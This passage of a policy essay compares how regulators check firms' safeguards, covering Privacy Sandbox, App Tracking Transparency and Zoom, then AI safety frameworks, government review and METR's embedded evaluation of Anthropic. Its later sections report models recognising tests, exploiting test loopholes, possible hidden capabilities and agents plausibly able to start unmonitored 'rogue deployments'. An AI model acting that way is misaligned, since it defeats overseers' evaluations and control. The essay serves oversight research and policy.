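Spain's data protection authority also warned World's operator in February 2026, days before World planned to resume scanning in Barcelona, that the plan could violate the GDPR. The warning was not a fine or a finding that World had broken the law (PPC Land, *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks*, 2026).

### Contact tracing in 2020

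Regulators can also welcome a privacy safeguard without giving up any authority. On 10 April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google announced a system to help health authorities build apps that warn people who have been near an infected person. It worked in four steps:

1. Each phone uses Bluetooth to broadcast random tokens, which change regularly, and saves the tokens it receives from phones nearby.
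2. A user who tests positive can choose to upload tokens from her phone to a server.
3. Other phones regularly download the tokens of infected users.
4. Each phone checks for a match itself and warns its owner if it finds one.

The system did not need names, locations or a central record of who had met whom. But someone who had seen only two friends that week might guess which of them was ill.

A week later, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) concluded in its *Information Commissioner's Opinion* (2020) that the design appeared to follow the principles of privacy by design. The ICO relied on documents the companies had published and had not tested any working software, so it worded its findings tentatively and reserved the right to change its mind.

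The ICO also limited its approval to the part that Apple and Google were building. A health authority could use their system in an app that also collected people's locations, and users might wrongly assume that the companies' protections covered the whole app. The ICO insisted that whoever ran such an app must still comply with data protection law, and that others must be able to audit how the app used the system. It also noted that the companies planned to move the system into the phones' operating systems, where users could not easily refuse it.

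Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, then promised oversight "during the life of the app" and asked for evidence that such projects worked in practice (quoted in DCD's *Combatting Covid-19 through data*). Her office, the ICO, wrote a detailed list of what it expected from developers. When the NHS app for England and Wales was about to launch that September, Denham said the list had been a reference point throughout the ICO's work on the app.

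## Whether a safeguard serves the public or the firm: privacy features under investigation

Apple and Google had no contact-tracing business to protect, so the ICO could concentrate on whether their system kept people's data safe. But both companies sell advertising, and Google earns most of its money from it. When each company limited how other firms could track people online, competition regulators investigated whether the privacy feature would also weaken the company's rivals.

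### Google's plan to replace cookies

A cookie is a short string of letters and numbers that a website stores in a visitor's browser and reads when she returns. A shop can use a first-party cookie, which belongs to the site she is visiting, to remember what is in her basket. A third-party cookie belongs to someone else, often an advertising company whose code runs on the page.

Suppose a woman looks at hiking boots in an online shop and then opens a newspaper's website. An advertising company with code on both sites has stored a cookie with the number 48213 in her browser. The company reads that number on both sites, so it recognises her browser at the newspaper and shows her the boots again. Over several months it can collect a long record of what she reads and buys. The newspaper also benefits, because advertisers pay more for a reader they know something about.

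Google planned to remove third-party cookies from its browser, Chrome, and replace them with a set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox. Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox had already restricted the cookies. Under Google's plan, the browser would keep the record of what the woman did and tell advertisers much less about her. The CMA's *Decision to accept commitments offered by Google* (2022) describes how the main tools would work. (The CMA is the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator.)

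- Topics would replace the detailed record with a few broad interests. Each week Chrome would choose the five subjects that best matched her browsing from a public list of 350. A website could learn at most three of them, one from each of the last three weeks.
- FLEDGE, later renamed Protected Audience, would let the shop ask Chrome to put her in a group of people who had looked at boots. When she opened the newspaper, Chrome would auction the advertising space on her own device, without telling the newspaper which group she was in.
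- Attribution Reporting would tell an advertiser that somebody had bought something after seeing its advertisement. The report would arrive late, and some reports would contain random data instead of the truth, which is the same idea as the coin flips in the drug survey.

### What the CMA feared

The CMA opened an investigation in January 2021, after businesses that depended on the cookies complained. It thought removing them would hurt Google's competitors much more than Google.

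Google sells advertising on its own sites, such as Search and YouTube, and also runs much of the technology other sites use to sell theirs. In the UK it had more than 90% of both search advertising and the market for the software that publishers use to fill their advertising space. Many people stay logged in to a Google account, so Google could still connect a search for boots with a video watched later on another device. A newspaper would know only what its readers did on the newspaper's own site.

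One of Google's proposals could have widened this gap. It would have let a company declare several websites to be a single party, and Google suggested that common ownership might decide which sites qualified. Google could then have kept tracking people between its own sites after tracking between separately owned sites, such as a newspaper and a shop, had ended.

The CMA had some evidence of the stakes from an earlier Google experiment, in which publishers who lost the cookies while their competitors kept them earned about 70% less per page view in the short run. Google replied that its own advertising on other companies' sites also relied on the cookies, and that publishers could use first-party cookies just as it did. Even if both points are true, a small publisher could still be far behind, because its first-party cookies cover much less of what people do than Google's do.

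The regulator also worried that Google could favour its own services in ways outsiders could not see, because ad auctions and the sorting of users' interests would happen in Chrome. Its other concern was that users might have little say in how the browser used their data for advertising.

### Commitments in place of a verdict

In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google and closed the investigation without deciding whether the company had broken the law. Google was still designing the tools, so nobody could yet tell how they would affect competition.

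Google promised not to design the tools to favour its own business and not to combine certain kinds of personal data for advertising once the cookies were gone. It had to consult other companies, explain to the CMA how it had used their comments, and publish test results. A monitoring trustee approved by the CMA would check that Google complied. Before removing the cookies, Google had to wait at least 60 days, during which the CMA could reopen the case. The commitments were to last six years, and the CMA could ask a court to enforce them.

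The CMA's approach is close to the position that overseers should inspect safeguards. It let Google keep building its privacy feature, but would not rely on Google's account of what the feature did. The CMA noted that other companies distrusted Google's stated intentions, partly because of Google's commercial incentives and partly because nobody independent was checking. The ICO also took part, so that a remedy for competition would not damage privacy.

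### What the tests found

The tests took place mostly in the first half of 2024. Google divided a sample of Chrome browsers into groups. Some kept the cookies, some had only the new tools, and some had neither. Advertising companies and publishers could compare what they earned from each group. Google and 23 other businesses submitted results.

According to the CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025), publishers earned around 30% less for each advertisement shown when the new tools replaced the cookies. On Google Ad Manager, which large publishers use to sell space, revenue fell by 27% with the tools but would have fallen by about 40% without them.

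The results only partly confirmed the fear that Google would escape the damage. Google estimated that Search would lose less than 10% of its revenue, but that YouTube would lose between 10% and 20%, which was within the range for advertising companies elsewhere on the web. Google's own sites kept a clearer advantage in measuring whether advertisements worked. The measurement error exceeded 20% for 15% of Search campaigns and 25% of YouTube campaigns. For two of the three Google products tested on other companies' sites, it exceeded 20% for more than two thirds of campaigns, even when counting only sales that followed a click.

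These figures probably overstate the harm somewhat, because few companies had adopted the tools, those that had were still learning to use them, and Google was still improving them. The CMA treated the results as a snapshot. The results are still much better evidence than the predictions Google and its critics had exchanged for three years, and they exist because the commitments required testing.

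### How the Sandbox ended

By the time the CMA published those results, Google had changed its plans twice. In July 2024 it said it would keep third-party cookies and ask each Chrome user whether to allow them. In April 2025 it dropped the plan to ask users. AdExchanger's *The CMA wants updated Privacy Sandbox commitments from Google by next month* described the ICO as "far from enthused" by the first decision.

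Google then asked the CMA to release it from the commitments. All fifteen organisations that responded to the consultation objected, many because they feared Google would change its mind again. The CMA (2025) answered that its concerns had depended on Google removing the cookies and that it had no evidence of a new plan to remove them. It released Google on 17 October 2025. The same day, Google announced that it was retiring Topics, Protected Audience, Attribution Reporting and several other tools.

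Google's rivals kept the cookies they relied on, and Chrome's users never got the promised protection. The CMA never ordered Google to keep the cookies, so it would be unfair to blame the regulator. But the case shows how hard it can be to protect both privacy and competition, because the tracking that worried privacy regulators also allowed smaller advertising companies to compete with Google.

### Apple's prompt

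Apple went ahead with its own change, App Tracking Transparency (ATT), in April 2021. Since then, an iPhone app has had to show a prompt asking for permission before it tracks a user across other companies' apps and websites. Only if the user agrees can the app read the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets different companies recognise the same device. Only 11% to 15% of users agreed soon after the launch, by one estimate, though an industry report put the average at 38% in early 2026, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026).

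Apple does not show this prompt for its own personalised advertising. It defines tracking as combining data from different companies, and says it uses only data from its own services, such as the App Store. It asks for permission in a separate prompt about "personalised ads".

The two prompts seem designed to produce different answers. The ATT prompt had a warning hand symbol and used the word "tracking", while Apple's own prompt referred to personalisation. Nick Heer, a technology writer quoted in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026), noticed that the button to refuse was at the top in the ATT prompt and at the bottom in Apple's.

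### Three regulators and a double question

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. Its *Targeted advertising* says that ATT's aim was legitimate but that Apple's implementation was neither necessary nor proportionate. The authority's main complaint was that users who agreed to tracking had to do so twice, because agreeing to Apple's prompt did not count as valid consent under French privacy law and publishers also had to show their own consent form. Users who refused had to do so only once. If one in five users who agreed to the first request gave up at the second, an app would lose a fifth of its consents, and no one would be better protected from unwanted tracking.

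The French authority also found that Apple had treated itself more leniently. Until iOS 15, Apple did not ask users of its own apps for consent, and France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined it separately for that. Later it asked once, while publishers had to ask twice. Small publishers suffered most, because they had little data of their own to use instead.

Apple's defence was that ATT protected users. The most useful evidence on this came from the CNIL, France's privacy regulator. It agreed that ATT did so, but advised that "a marginal improvement" in the prompt would keep that protection and remove the duplication that harmed publishers.

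The Italian Competition Authority (2025) reached much the same conclusion and fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025. It said Apple should have let developers obtain consent in one step with the same level of protection. Apple said it would appeal and defended its "strong privacy protections", according to TechCentral.ie's *Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature* (2025). Apple's appeal against the French fine was pending in April 2026, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

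Neither authority redesigned the prompt. France left it to Apple to decide how to comply, as Capital Brief's *Apple hit with €150m fine over tracking system* reported. Germany did the opposite. In August 2026 its competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, imposed no fine but made binding a detailed set of changes that Apple had offered:

- The hand symbol and the word "tracking" will disappear, and the wording and order of the choices in Apple's two prompts will become more alike.
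- Publishers will be able to explain in up to 4,000 characters why they want the data. They currently get one or two sentences.
- A publisher whose consent form meets the legal requirements may combine it with Apple's prompt, so that the user answers once.

Apple has four months from receiving the decision to make the changes, so the deadline is around mid-December 2026. The arrangement applies only to users in Germany, and an independent trustee will supervise it for seven years.

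PPC Land reports that the case ended without a finding of infringement, and that Apple rejected the regulator's preliminary view entirely. The advertising federation ZAW, which helped bring the complaint, overstated the result when it announced that the regulator had found a breach of competition law (*Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach* (2026)).

### Protecting users and disadvantaging rivals

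Apple's concern for privacy may have been sincere despite these cases. Germany's data protection authorities viewed ATT favourably, partly because some apps were not following privacy law. But a feature that protects users can also disadvantage rivals, and protecting users does not excuse that disadvantage.

The German remedy may even have a drawback for users. Ingo Dachwitz expects longer and more complicated prompts (Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*). The regulator's president, Andreas Mundt, said it was "expressly not our aim" to raise consent as far as possible. But a company can treat its rivals equally either by making the warning about its own advertising as stern as the one about theirs, or by softening both. Competition law mostly requires that the prompts match, so someone else has to make sure that both warn users well.

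In September 2026, lawyers acting for app developers brought a £2 billion claim against Apple in London. Apple responded that it was "bound by the exact same requirements as all developers" (quoted in Tsai (2026), in *UK App Tracking Transparency Lawsuit*). That may be literally true, but only Apple, which wrote the requirement, can easily avoid it. The requirement applies to anyone who combines data from different companies, and Apple doesn't need to, because so much of what people do on an iPhone passes through Apple's own services.

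Apple has a reasonable argument for drawing the line there. People who buy an app from Apple expect Apple to know about it, but they may never have heard of a company that collects their data from twenty apps. This justifies a stricter rule for such companies, but it doesn't explain why Apple put the refusal button at the top of one prompt and the bottom of the other.

### Zoom and the missing safeguard

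ATT and the Privacy Sandbox tools were real features, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the video-meeting company Zoom of advertising a safeguard it did not have.

Zoom had told customers since at least 2016, including in guides for healthcare providers, that it protected meetings with end-to-end encryption. With this encryption, only the people in a meeting hold the keys, so the company carrying the call cannot listen. This is a strong form of the claim that a safeguard makes harm impossible. According to the FTC's November 2020 complaint, Zoom kept keys on its own servers that could have given it access to customers' meetings.

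The complaint listed other false claims. Zoom had promised 256-bit encryption but used 128-bit, which mattered less because a 128-bit key is still far too long to guess. It had also said it encrypted recorded meetings as soon as they ended, but it kept some unencrypted for up to 60 days.

Customers could not easily have discovered any of this from the app. Journalists and security researchers exposed the encryption claim in spring 2020, when the pandemic had moved much of the world's work and teaching onto Zoom. The company then conceded that its use of "end-to-end" differed from the usual meaning, and it began to offer actual end-to-end encryption that October.

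Zoom settled without admitting the allegations. It had to set up a security programme and accept independent assessments every two years for twenty years, much as Google had after Buzz. It paid no fine. Two of the five commissioners dissented, objecting that the settlement did too little for the customers Zoom had misled. The FTC did not have to prove that Zoom meant to deceive anyone, because under American consumer law a claim can be deceptive even if the company believes it.

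### Signs of cover

Regulators can rarely prove why a company built a safeguard, and a company may have several reasons. But they can look for signs that a safeguard shields the firm from rules or competition more than it protects the public. The table compares the three cases on four such signs.

| Sign | Zoom | Privacy Sandbox | App Tracking Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | Yes, according to the FTC | Not found | Not found |
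| The firm exempts itself | Not found | Feared, and ruled out by the commitments | Found in France and Italy, and in Germany's preliminary view |
| The relief sought is wider than the protection | Zoom sought no relief | Not found | In part, since privacy did not justify asking twice |
| The firm refuses testing | Not found | No, Google took part in tests | Not found |

The Privacy Sandbox shows none of the signs clearly, yet the CMA had good reason to intervene, because even a sincere and well-tested safeguard can damage competition if a dominant company builds it. The signs help to detect when a safeguard is a cover for the firm's own interests, but they are no substitute for measuring its effects.

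A false claim is the most serious sign that a safeguard serves the firm, because it leaves people exposed to a danger they think they have avoided. It may still come from confusion, as Zoom's explanation suggested. An exemption can also be innocent if the firm's reason explains the whole difference in treatment. Apple's reason explains only some of the difference between its prompts.

Requests for too much relief from oversight are easier to find among the earlier cases. World claimed its split iris codes fell outside privacy law while it still used them to recognise people. The handover by Ooki DAO's founders protected customers from theft, but the founders presented it as a way to escape regulators. Legislators could apply the same test to Illinois's SB 3444 by comparing the lawsuits it would block with the harms that AI developers' safeguards prevent.

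No regulator in the three cases reported that a firm had refused to allow testing. A refusal also wouldn't prove that a safeguard serves the firm, since a firm may have a good reason to keep some details from the public, as NuScale did with its earthquake threshold. A firm has a much weaker excuse for refusing a regulator that is bound to secrecy.

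## Whether outsiders can check AI developers' safeguards

AI developers also have reasons for secrecy, since details of a safeguard can help an attacker get round it and details of a training method can help a rival. But few American officials have the right to demand those details even in confidence, so outsiders mostly depend on what a developer publishes and whom it gives access.

To have an outside check waived, a developer would have to show that its safeguards work and that it will maintain them even when that becomes expensive.

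### What a test can prove

Suppose testers send a model 1,000 requests for help with a weapon, and it refuses them all. If those requests were a fair sample of the ones users would make, the testers could be 95% confident that the model complies less than about 0.3% of the time. If users made 100,000 such requests in a year, the model could still comply with about 300 of them. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, the testers would need about three million refusals in a row.

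Attackers don't send a fair sample, because they keep rewording a request until it works, as they did in the prompt injection tests.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as it does afterwards. But the second full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer could therefore miss a dangerous capability before release, even if it ran every test it had promised.

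The same report gives some evidence that companies act on their test results. In 2025 several of them added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This was the careful choice, short of holding the models back. But if a model may be able to give such help, the public's protection depends on the safeguards, so how well they perform in use matters much more.

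There is little public evidence on whether outsiders can check AI developers' safeguards. A hospital can usually establish whether a stolen laptop was encrypted, but an AI developer may never learn that somebody got past its filters, since its logs show only the misuse that its monitors detected. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote in a foreword to the report that risk management for AI has "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps".

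Some developers try to fill these gaps with a safety case, which usually argues that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would contain it, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three arguments. On misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm from the kinds of misalignment it considers more likely.

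Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This is a serious weakness because a model that recognised the tests could make both the hidden-capability claim and the misalignment claim look stronger than they are. The argument's several layers are much less reassuring if one mistake can undermine more than one of them.

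Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may lock in useless rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof. This dilemma is less of a problem when a government is deciding whether to waive an existing rule than when it is considering a new one, because the developer is requesting the waiver and has to justify it. The NRC, for example, did not have to show that Oklo's reactor was dangerous before refusing it a licence.

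### Marks for twelve frameworks

Whether a company will keep its safeguards working depends partly on what it has committed to. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI developers' risk management, graded the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies. They used 65 criteria, weighted by importance and drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

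Each criterion has a checklist. One, for example, covers whether the company has said how much risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A company gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 10% for barely acknowledging it, 25% for a partial answer, 50% for a decent one with important gaps, 75% for a thorough one, and 90% or 100% for an excellent one. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than loose ones such as "we may consider". One researcher marked three of the four parts and another marked the fourth. Two more then checked all the marks for consistency.

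Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best answer any of the twelve gave on each criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the framework | What it should cover | Median | Copying the best answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known dangers, and ways to find new ones | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Limits on risk, and how to measure against them | 17% | 39% |
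| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks and what the public learns | 20% | 75% |

The largest gap is in governance, where few companies use the good models that exist. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described that role in detail. Braithwaite would have found this alarming, since most of these frameworks describe nothing like his independent compliance unit.

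The loose wording also makes the frameworks harder to enforce by law. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but a developer that has written only that it "may consider" a pause does not violate its framework by continuing. Fining developers for breaking their own commitments also gives them a reason to commit to less. Several frameworks measure risk against what competitors are doing, so the whole industry could lower its standards together without any company breaking a commitment.

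xAI is an example of how a commitment can shrink. Its draft framework set specific limits on what a model could do before the company had to respond. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits in tests of hacking ability. The final framework appeared in August without those limits. The company had also promised to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them.

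The marks have some weaknesses, which the researchers mostly acknowledge. They graded companies against practices that aviation had decades to develop, so low marks were likely. They also judged documents rather than conduct, so a careful company that publishes little would score below a careless one with a well-written framework. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The ranking also depends on the method. Meta finished just above Google DeepMind here, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other documents, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Some of the frameworks have since changed, and Anthropic replaced its own in February 2026.

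So the ranking of the twelve frameworks means little. The finding that even the best framework leaves most decisions to the company is more reliable, because the researchers published the quotation behind every score and anyone can check the scoring. They concluded that only independent auditing could show which companies do more than they promise and which do less.

### A look before release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to submit their most capable models for US government review before release. The order did not give the government a right to examine models. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had called off a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier draft, and that he told reporters he would not do anything to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China. That draft had proposed a 90-day review. After industry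 objected, the signed order allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land.

The order mostly formalized existing practice. According to the consulting firm EY, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already announced voluntary agreements with several developers on 5 May for early access to their models. In early August, White House officials reviewed the detailed arrangements with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, reports that the scheme promises companies confidentiality and uses a classified threshold.

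Government testers can therefore test the model itself, which is much better than reading a framework. They can also use secret knowledge about weapons or hacking that private auditors lack, as Lehane argued in his letter to Newsom. But the order gives them no power to stop a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation alleges that the administration regularly blocks releases anyway, on unspecified criteria. If so, the review is less voluntary than it looks, and developers can't know in advance how to pass.

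If the classified threshold decides which models need a review, outsiders can't tell whether a model that skipped one should have had it. They also can't use the results to judge the developer's safeguards, so this kind of review could justify a waiver only to people willing to trust the officials who granted it. Still, there are good reasons not to publish a list of the hacking skills that worry the government.

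A review before release also comes too late for some dangers, because companies use new models before they sell them. *Progress Report* (2026), from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human knowing. A review of finished products would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in either.

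### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of protection: controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

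The phrase "morally binding" is accurate, since the accord has no legal force and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding rules.

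A public promise still has some value because journalists and employees can hold a company to it. A company that falsely claimed to have commissioned audits might also face a deception case like the one the FTC brought against Zoom. The accord's list includes outside auditors and the board, and judging by the marks for governance, many companies would not have written such a list themselves.

The outside audits matter most here, because the companies run the other three layers themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Avani Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain if companies had to hire accredited auditors. Her question is still a good one, because a company that picks and pays its own auditor and decides what the auditor may read can comply with the accord without learning anything unwelcome. Credit rating agencies worked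 on similar terms before the 2008 financial crisis.

### Evaluators inside the company

Two weeks before the accord, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed a more intrusive check in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that developers should slow down so that safety work could keep up. As a first step, he proposed that every frontier company take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

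Anthropic began this arrangement on 15 October with six people from METR. It gave them company computers, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

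In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. Independent evaluators could read the unpublished information and tell the public their conclusions. Anthropic thought evaluators should be experts, hold no shares in the company, and not depend on it for money. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

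Letting outsiders look through a company's own systems addresses one of the complaints about Boeing, that the FAA learned about MCAS in fragments. Outsiders with this access have a better chance of finding awkward results that were left out of the summary.

But unlike bank supervisors, who can order a bank to change, METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. Gyges (2026) made this the main point of a harsh attack on the plan, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, in September, before Anthropic had announced the terms. Gyges wrote that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, and that METR has too few people for the job and is too close to the AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of these employees. An accountant would normally have to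 step aside from auditing a firm where a former partner works.

Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since there was no stronger oversight for it to replace. The point about friendships is fair but hard to act on, because few people outside these companies and their social circle understand frontier models well enough to check the safeguards. The point about authority seems right. METR may understand Anthropic's models quite well, but it has no power to block a release. The FAA did have the power to ground the 737 MAX, though it did not understand MCAS until after the first crash.

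### METR's reports on Anthropic

METR had already shown that a reviewer can be useful without any power over the developer. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion anyway because of other evidence, including its own tests. Its criticism was still useful because Anthropic could reach a wrong conclusion in a later report if it used the same methods.

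Some reviews have been much lighter. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR's largest study of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for safeguards because a company that uses its models to help build their successors could improve them faster than it can work out how to control them. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use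 of its models.

The evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models and internal data on training. They did not try those models and had not asked to. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic could refuse individual requests but gave the evaluators more than they had expected.

Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or by 3 times. The public part of the evidence, an index that combines many tests, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. The team guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up.

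### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

These numbers matter because they are near a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches the threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. Brinsa reports that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

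METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review and did not see the private evidence, concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

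Anthropic's August statement was not false. With this much uncertainty, nobody could have shown that the true figure was above two. But it would have led a reader to think the company was comfortably below its threshold, when its own staff thought it might be above. Boeing's description of MCAS as an addition to an older system had a similar effect on the FAA. However, Boeing's employees had chosen their wording to avoid scrutiny, and nothing METR published suggests that Anthropic's had.

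If a regulator had been asked to waive a check based on the August report, it would have needed METR or a similar outside group to find out how close the company was to the threshold. The evidence for the waiver would therefore have depended on the quality of that group's check.

### What Anthropic removed

The public cannot repeat METR's check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

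METR could at least say that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It did not endorse Anthropic's reasons for the redactions. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

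McCandlish's reason has some merit. If the industry is moving too fast, as Amodei believes, publishing details that would speed it up would be a mistake. But a company would also want to hide the same details to stay ahead of its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which motive was behind a particular redaction.

A common solution is to show the evidence to officials who must keep it secret. The NRC read NuScale's earthquake threshold and ruled on it without publishing the number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A subpoena could work once, but a regulator with a standing right to the data could examine it without waiting for a controversy.

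Anthropic has given outsiders the most access, so it has received criticism that a more secretive rival would have avoided. METR has also worked with other companies. It lists projects in which it attacked the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their agents, as well as a brief investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. It would be a pity if the November reports led other companies to refuse outsiders access.

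### Promises or a law

One of the better arguments for keeping outside checks voluntary is that companies may give evaluators more access. A company that expects an examiner's findings to lead to a fine will have its lawyers decide what the examiner sees, and METR might not have got such wide access under those conditions. Voluntary arrangements are also easy to change, which is useful while nobody is sure which tests work. They can also start quickly. Anthropic had evaluators in its offices about a month after Amodei proposed the idea, and Congress has rarely passed a law that fast.

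Amodei also thinks good practice spreads without a law, in what he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes in his November essay that after a few such conversations, other companies become much more interested in the practice.

Voluntary disclosure probably works for companies that compete for the same recruits and care about the same reputation, but it works less well for others. Stelling and colleagues note that six companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework had not done so, and that the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the promise nor published a framework. A company that discloses voluntarily can also stop, most likely when money is short or a rival is catching up, which is when outsiders would most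 want to check its safeguards.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accordingly argued in November that Congress should make such checks compulsory. He proposed five principles for a law:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. They would have to accept testing and audits.
3. They would have to take in embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human involvement, and those build better ones still.
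5. Government and industry would control the pace of frontier development more generally.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Dario Amodei's argument that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their models and on whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold one back. Amodei argues that commercial competition pushes developers to be less careful. He still believes in the "race to the top", but progress has become so fast that he no longer thinks leading by example is enough. Anthropic had begun to follow parts of his plan voluntarily. He would let states pass stricter laws, and he opposes treating compliance as a defence against lawsuits.

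The usual objection in Washington is that an American law would slow down only American companies, not Chinese ones. Amodei's reply, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the United States has other ways to restrain China, such as controls on chip exports, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. This is persuasive for audits and evaluators, which take up staff time but need not delay a model by much, though less so for a speed limit, which would deliberately use up some of the lead.

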